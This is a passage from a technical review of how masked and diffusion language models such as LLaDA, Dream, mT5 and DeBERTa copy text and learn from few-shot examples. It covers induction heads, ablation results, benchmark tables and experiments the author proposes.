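Removing the outlier lowered LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of arithmetic word problems from 83% to 0%, while removing Llama's largest dimension lowered its accuracy by only 4 points. In one example about buying glasses, LLaDA without the outlier answered by repeating the word "buy". This is poor evidence of a copying circuit, even though the word was in the question, because damaged language models often get stuck in loops.

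To test whether diffusion training causes the collapse, Conzelmann and colleagues trained a causal model and a diffusion model, each with 160 million parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The diffusion model developed the same pattern as LLaDA, but Dream did not, which is another reason to be careful about generalising from converted models.

A different method, the sparse autoencoder, could reveal the neighbour tags directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a residual-stream vector down into a few active features from a large set, many of which people can interpret. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at six depths in both LLaDA and Dream, with one version for masked positions and another for visible ones.

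The masked version is well suited to studying copying, because a feature that distinguishes one blank from another must depend on the blank's position or on what earlier layers have written there. For example, a feature that is active whenever the word to the left is a number would be evidence of a neighbour tag. The autoencoders have about 16,000 features at each depth, which is too few to have one for every possible neighbour, but they could represent groups of similar words.

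Wang and colleagues showed that adding some features' directions to the residual stream at every denoising step made the text more about the corresponding concepts, often more effectively than in causal models. However, the features describe the residual stream as a whole, so they don't identify the heads that wrote the information. An experiment on copying would have to check which features at a blank change when its neighbours change, and whether removing those features stops the model from finding the source.

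### How to test LLaDA for the two-sided circuit

The method that Catruna and Radoi used on small models would work on LLaDA with some changes. They note that their results may not extend to larger models with MLPs, and no known study had applied the method to LLaDA by December 2026.

The first step would be to run their copying tests with neighbours visible on the left, on the right or on both sides. The distance between the copies should also vary, to rule out heads that attend at a fixed distance.

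Researchers could then use attention from the blanks to identify candidate neighbour heads and induction heads. Because a model of this size probably has several heads for each function, they should remove the candidates in groups and compare the effect with removing random groups of heads from the same layers. If the circuit is two-sided, removing the neighbour heads for either side should weaken copying and, on conflicting prompts, shift the model's predictions towards the other side, as it did in the small models.

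Attention scores in LLaDA can't be split exactly, as they could in the small models, because LLaDA has MLPs and normalisation. Researchers could instead remove the neighbour heads' output at only one position. Removing it at the blank would show whether the induction heads' queries depend on it, and removing it at the source would show whether their keys do. In the two-sided circuit, either change should reduce attention to the source.

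Layer collapse makes one more control necessary. Removing a head that helps maintain the large outlier could damage every prediction, including copying. A head should therefore count as part of a copying circuit only if removing it leaves predictions on ordinary, non-repeated text mostly intact.

The same heads could then help explain LLaDA's gain from retrieved passages. If removing the induction heads cut the gain from 25.7 points to 10 and left the score without passages unchanged, about 60% of the gain would depend on those heads. If the gain barely changed, LLaDA probably finds answers mainly by meaning or has other heads that can take over.

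Dream would also be worth testing, even though it was initialized from Qwen, a causal model. Qwen can't have next-token heads, so any that Dream uses for copying must have acquired that role during diffusion training, even if the heads that match on the left came from Qwen. The matched models that Conzelmann and colleagues trained would take less compute to test. They would also be a good place to begin because they have the MLPs that Catruna and Radoi's models lack and differ from each other only in their training objective.

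## Few-shot learning in masked and diffusion models

Few-shot learning can require more than finding and copying an answer, because the worked examples in the prompt show how to handle a new question but may not contain its answer. Masked and diffusion models can learn from such examples, and on some tests they match or beat causal models of similar size. It is unclear whether induction heads are responsible, because the direct evidence for their role in few-shot learning comes from causal models.

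### Translation with mT5

For several years, researchers mostly studied few-shot learning in causal models, above all GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A model trained to fill short gaps tends to produce only a few words, even when the task calls for a sentence. In *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2022) found a way to get longer outputs from mT5, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. Its encoder processes the prompt with attention in both directions, and its decoder generates the missing text from left to right.

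One study gave mT5 two sentences with their translations and a third with a gap in place of its translation. mT5 often translated only the beginning of the third sentence. The study therefore kept only the first word of the output, added it to the prompt and ran the model again, repeating this until the model produced a stop token. From English to Russian, this raised the spBLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 1.9 to 20.1.

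Across 182 language pairs, mT5 had an average translation score of 12.3 with two examples. XGLM, a causal model twice as large, averaged 12.2 with 32 examples, and a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 5.0. Patel and colleagues concede that attention in both directions may not explain the result, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and settings.

The examples may have taught mT5 little about translation itself. It scored 13.2 when the researchers replaced the human translations with mT5's own, though this version also chose the best output from four prompts. A model can hardly learn new vocabulary from its own translations, so the examples probably served mainly to show the task and the format. Two examples made almost no difference to summaries of news articles. For questions about a passage, 16 examples raised the share of exactly correct answers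 from 30.2% to 35.4%. The answers in that test are phrases from the passage, so copying is enough once the model has learned what form the answer should take.

### DeBERTa against GPT-3

DeBERTa is closer to the original BERT, since it has no separate decoder. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) tested versions of DeBERTa with up to 1.5 billion parameters on the tasks OpenAI had used for GPT-3, without further training.

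To generate text from left to right, Samuel adds a mask to the end of the prompt, replaces it with the token DeBERTa predicts, and adds another mask. DeBERTa's training inputs always included an end-of-text marker. If the marker directly follows the mask, the model tends to end the sentence immediately, so Samuel puts two more masks between them.

For multiple-choice questions, he ranks the possible answers by a modified version of the quantity behind pseudo-perplexity. If $c$ is the prompt and $w$ a candidate answer, its score is

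$$\sum_i \log p\left(w_i \mid c,\; w_{<i},\; \mathrm{M}\,\mathrm{M}\,\mathrm{M},\; w_{>i+2}\right).$$

The three masks hide the token being scored and the two after it. If only the scored token were hidden, the model could guess it from the later pieces of the same word. Scored that way, "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" came out about ten million times more probable than "super" in DeBERTa. Hiding the two extra tokens raised accuracy on one reading-comprehension task from 80.9% to 87.1%.

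With one example per task, the largest DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 68.9. The table compares DeBERTa with a GPT-3 of similar size, both without examples and with several.

| | DeBERTa, no examples | DeBERTa, several | GPT-3 (1.3B), no examples | GPT-3 (1.3B), several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
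| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 61.0 | 68.8 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| Translation (average) | 1.3 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 24.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 6.9 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 32.1 |

DeBERTa already led by 9.5 points on SuperGLUE without any examples, and the examples raised both models' scores by about 4 points. Its high score therefore reflects how well it understands language more than how much it learns from the prompt. The gain also varied across tests. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, DeBERTa stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, however many examples it had.

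DeBERTa's weakness at quiz questions may come from relying on context during training. Samuel suggests that a masked model can often find a fact in the text around the blank, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. If so, the model would do worse when a question comes without a passage. DeBERTa's smaller training corpus could also be responsible.

The comparison with GPT-3 has other confounds. DeBERTa was trained on 78 gigabytes of text, against more than 570 for GPT-3. But DeBERTa went through its text many times, so it used about three times as much computation as the GPT-3 model in the table and processed over three times as many tokens, though only 15% of them counted towards its loss. OpenAI had chosen most of the prompts for GPT-3, which may have favoured that model.

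DeBERTa's training sequences also had at most 512 tokens, which is short for a prompt full of examples. When Samuel used the same number of examples for every SuperGLUE task, most of the improvement came from the first four, and performance fell from eight onwards. He attributes the fall mainly to the model processing longer prompts imperfectly.

DeBERTa can nevertheless copy over long distances. It retrieved a random six-digit number from collections of essays much longer than the sequences it was trained on. It copied invented words less reliably. When asked to use the made-up vegetable "yalubalu" in a sentence, it wrote "yambolula", though it reproduced "Burringo" and "Gigamuru" correctly.

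Samuel's way of generating text may make such errors more likely. The blank has visible text on its left but only masks and the end marker on its right, so a two-sided copying circuit can use only the left context. With text visible on only one side, Catruna and Radoi's small diffusion models copied less well than matched causal models.

Newer encoders could remove several of these confounds. ModernBERT accepts much longer inputs than BERT, and the paired models in Ettin share their training data and design. Running Samuel's tests on Ettin with 0, 1, 4 and 16 examples would show whether the training objective affects how much each additional example helps, separately from any effect on performance without examples.

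### LLaDA with one to sixteen examples

Nie and colleagues describe LLaDA as competitive with Llama 3, a causal model of the same size, at in-context learning. Such comparisons usually use benchmarks with a fixed number of examples, so the scores reflect both what a model learns from the prompt and what it learned in training. Varying the number of examples separates the two better.

Xue, Li and Saha (2026), in *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models*, prompted LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with additional training on preferences, with 64 questions per task. They kept each question fixed and increased the number of examples from 1 to 16.

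| Task | What the model has to do | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment codes | Label a film review with one of two arbitrary letters | 14.0% | 76.5% |
| List functions | Apply an unstated rule to a list of numbers | 33.3% | 74.7% |
| Artificial language | Translate words into invented ones and repeat some of them | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Film director | Extract the director's name from a sentence | 64.1% | 94.9% |

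These gains are too large to come from the model's prior knowledge alone. In the sentiment task, for example, the researchers drew new letters for the two sentiments in each prompt. The model can't know these letters in advance, and a prompt with one example shows it only one of them.

Accuracy also rose between 1 and 16 examples on every task for two other diffusion models and for Qwen3-8B, a causal model, so few-shot learning is not limited to one kind of model. But the comparison between the two kinds is not fair, because Xue and colleagues gave the diffusion models the number of tokens in each answer, while Qwen had to determine when to stop. On the list task with four examples, diffusion models kept only 35% to 48% of their accuracy when a separate model's length predictions replaced the correct lengths.

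The tasks use copying in different ways. When the answer is a director's name, it is already in the question, so the examples only have to show which part to copy. In the list task, a typical rule is to reverse the numbers, so the answer rearranges tokens from the question. In the artificial language task, the examples contain translations such as "zkl" for "pollinate", but no earlier passage contains the whole answer. The model has to work out which invented word belongs to which English one, put the translations in a new order and double the right ones.

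Xue and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct answer when the examples' outputs were visible and when masks replaced them. With outputs $E$, full prompt $z$ and candidate answer $u$, the difference is

$$R(u)=\log\frac{P(u\mid z)}{P(u\mid z \text{ with } E \text{ masked})}.$$

For correct answers, this quantity generally grew with the number of examples. The examples' inputs remain visible in both cases, so the model must be using the outputs as well as recognising the subject matter. This test changes only the prompt, so it does not show which heads carry the information.

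LLaDA did not use the examples as fully as it could. When the researchers sampled 64 answers and chose among them with weights proportional to $e^{R/2}$, accuracy on the sentiment task with four examples rose by 14.4 points. Gains on the other three tasks ranged from 2.9 to 6.6 points. The method can also favour wrong answers, because $R$ measures how strongly the examples support an answer, not how likely it is to be correct.

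A diffusion model can also fill in several answers in one prompt. Given 16 examples of a list function, LLaDA got 73.6% of answers right with one blank to fill and 72.3% with eight. In a separate test, the researchers revealed the correct answers one by one. Masking the original examples' outputs generally affected later answers less than earlier ones, which suggests that finished answers can serve as new examples.

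### Where the question goes

A causal model can use only the examples that come before the question, but a diffusion model can also read those that come after it. In *Where to Place the Query?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the question and its blank answer in each of the five possible positions among four examples, in both LLaDA and Dream.

One study measured how much accuracy varied when the question moved to a different position in the prompt and when the examples were changed. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average standard deviation was 1.2 points across positions and 1.4 points across sets of examples. On Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, position mattered more, at 2.4 points compared with 1.4 for the choice of examples. Across the five benchmarks, the two effects were broadly similar in size.

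The difference between the first and last positions could be much larger than these averages suggest.

| | LLaDA, question last | LLaDA, question first | Dream, question last | Dream, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 70.8% | 61.4% | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 23.6% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 48.8% | 41.0% | 65.2% | 46.3% |
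| Sudoku | 79.0% | 83.0% | 30.0% | 86.4% |
| Countdown | 31.0% | 32.0% | 48.1% | 34.7% |

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. LLaDA's GSM8K scores differ by 9.4 points between two of the five positions, so the standard deviation across positions must be at least 3 points, well above the reported average of 1.2. The examples behind the table may have been unusually sensitive to position. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because both models did better on word problems with the question last and on Sudoku with the question first.

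Li and colleagues link this to the order in which the models write. The models filled in GSM8K answers almost strictly from left to right when the question came last, but started at both ends and finished in the middle when it came first. A word problem needs its intermediate steps before its result, so writing the end early could force the model to commit to a result too soon. Sudoku has no such natural order. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not control the writing order separately from the question's position.

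If visible neighbouring text makes a blank easier to fill, we would also expect the model to write from both ends. The last blank has visible text on its right when an example follows the answer, but not when the question ends the prompt. Any use of nearby context would have this effect, so writing from both ends is not evidence for the copying circuit in particular.

The study also measured attention from the question to each example, averaged over all layers and generation steps. On Sudoku, most of this attention went to the examples next to the question. This is only weak evidence against induction heads. An induction head should attend to a matching example wherever it is, but a handful of such heads would barely affect an average over the whole network, and the examples don't contain the solution to a new Sudoku puzzle for a head to copy.

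The study did not include a condition without examples, so its results don't show how much the examples helped when the question came first. A causal model would gain nothing from examples placed after the question. Comparing LLaDA's performance with and without them would therefore be a simple test of whether it learns from examples to the right of the question.

### Regression, where copying fails

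In-context linear regression makes the limits of copying precise. In the experiment from the first section, Wang and colleagues drew a hidden vector $w$ with $d$ random components for each prompt. The model saw 20 examples, each a random vector $x_j$ with the number $y_j=w^\top x_j$, and then had to predict $w^\top x$ for new vectors $x$.

Suppose the model copies the answer from one of the examples. If every component of $w$ and the vectors has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

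$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top x-w^\top x_j)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2=2d .$$

Ignoring the examples and always predicting 0 gives an error of $d$, half the error of copying from a randomly chosen example. In 20 dimensions, even copying from the most similar of 20 examples is only about as good as predicting 0, because random vectors in so many dimensions are rarely close together.

The examples still contain enough information for an exact answer. If the new vector is a combination of the old ones, the same combination of the old answers is correct:

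$$x=\sum_j a_j x_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y=\sum_j a_j y_j .$$

Finding the weights $a_j$ means solving a system of equations, which requires comparing the examples with each other as well as with the question. Some weights will usually be negative, which attention weights cannot be. An induction head that averages the answers of similar examples therefore can't produce the solution alone, though other components could build on what such heads retrieve.

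Wang and colleagues trained causal and diffusion models from scratch on this task, with the same number of parameters in each comparison. At 10 dimensions, every kind of model did reasonably well. At 20 dimensions, the causal models' error fell almost to zero, while ordinary masked diffusion models often stalled at an error between 10 and 15, with large differences between runs. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 20. The harder version also provides less information relative to the number of unknowns, since 20 examples are just enough to determine $w$ at 20 dimensions but twice as many as needed at 10.

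The next experiments changed how the diffusion models generate text. A variant called Jigsaw divides the text into short blocks, starts with the block it predicts with the most confidence, and generates each block from left to right. It matched the causal models at 20 dimensions. A second variant, Scatter, also generates from left to right within blocks but works on all blocks at the same time. Its error fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 4.

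Left-to-right writing within blocks is therefore not enough for a full recovery. Jigsaw also hides the blocks it has to fill from one another during training, so each prediction depends only on the completed text and the earlier part of its own block. This removes unfinished answers that might interfere, which could account for part of the improvement. Training an ordinary masked diffusion model with the same restriction would help separate this effect from that of left-to-right writing.

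The failure at regression is weak evidence about induction heads in masked models, since a model could fail at regression and still copy perfectly. But it suggests that random masking can make other forms of in-context learning harder to train, at least in small models trained on a single task. The weakness is specific to certain tasks, since in the same study masked diffusion models solved nearly all Sudoku puzzles and causal models solved none.

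### Does induction explain few-shot learning?

The strict copying circuit would help only a little on a typical few-shot prompt. In the sentiment task, every answer comes after "Output:" and before a line break, so a head that matches only these neighbours would match all the examples' answers equally well. With eight positive and eight negative reviews, it would give each answer letter half of its attention. This would narrow the answer down to two letters but not show which is correct.

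A looser form of induction could. Suppose earlier layers write a review's sentiment into the position of its answer, and a head's attention score is higher by $a$ for examples with the same sentiment as the question. The correct letter then receives

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+1}$$

of the attention that the head pays to the answers. An advantage of only 1.2 would bring this share to about 77%, close to LLaDA's accuracy with 16 examples. Attention shares are not the same as accuracy, but the calculation shows that even weak matching by meaning could be valuable when every example offers one of two answers. The heads in the small diffusion models needed a much larger advantage because they had to pick one source out of hundreds of positions.

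Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might generalise in this way, and noted that repeating an arbitrary sequence is already a simple form of few-shot learning. The best test so far is *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Crosbie and Shutova took two causal models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and removed the heads that attended most strongly to the right places in repeated random text.

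In one task, the model labels a group of four letters "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it distinguishes a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table shows accuracy with ten examples; guessing gives about 50%.

| | Intact model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% of heads removed |
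|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

For the third column, the researchers kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In the word-pair task, "similar" meant belonging to the same category, such as fruit. Accuracy again fell much further than when they removed random heads, so the models depend on this attention pattern and not just on something else the heads do. In InternLM, blocking the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did. This may be because a blocked head attends to other tokens and adds misleading information, while a removed head contributes only its average output.

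The results on ordinary language tasks varied more. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of its induction heads eliminated 63.8% of the gain from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In hate speech detection, removing induction heads did not reduce the gain much more than removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova tested blocking the pattern only on the artificial tasks, and they note that other mechanisms may also contribute.

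One such mechanism involves function-vector heads, which condense the examples into a vector that represents the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that these heads are distinct from induction heads in the causal models GPT-2 and Pythia, but that a head that scores high as one type tends to score high as the other. Removing a head because it scores well on repeated text may therefore also remove part of the task representation.

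Training experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that all few-shot learning develops from copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* left repeated token pairs out of the training loss, which cut accuracy on repeated random text by 66%, and by 89% in a stricter version. The models still learned to infer tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, even without the sudden fall in loss that usually accompanies induction heads. Some copying ability remained and may have contributed, but a model evidently doesn't need strong copying to learn in context.

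Causal models therefore seem to use induction for some few-shot tasks and other mechanisms for others. It is reasonable to expect the same of masked and diffusion models, since small ones have induction heads and large ones learn from examples. But no known study has removed induction heads from a masked or diffusion language model and measured its few-shot performance. The evidence for induction heads in BERT comes from attention maps, and the interventions in protein models tested only copying from repeats.

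Testing LLaDA this way would require a slightly different version of Crosbie and Shutova's experiment. Researchers would have to choose heads by their attention from masked positions, then block matches on both sides of the answer. If they blocked only attention to tokens that follow similar ones, the heads could still use matches on the right whenever an example comes after the question. Researchers could then compare how much performance drops on the sentiment task, where the answer is one of the letters in the prompt, and on list functions that require a new number.

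The examples should also separate copying from applying a rule. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) does this with tasks in which copying a similar example gives one answer and applying the mappings in the prompt gives another. In Xue and colleagues' artificial language, the prompt could include a sentence that differs from the question by one word. A model that relied on copying would tend to repeat that sentence's translation unchanged, while one that had learned the rule would replace the corresponding word in the translation. If removing LLaDA's induction heads reduced only the copied answers, its few-shot learning on this task would depend mainly on something other than those heads.
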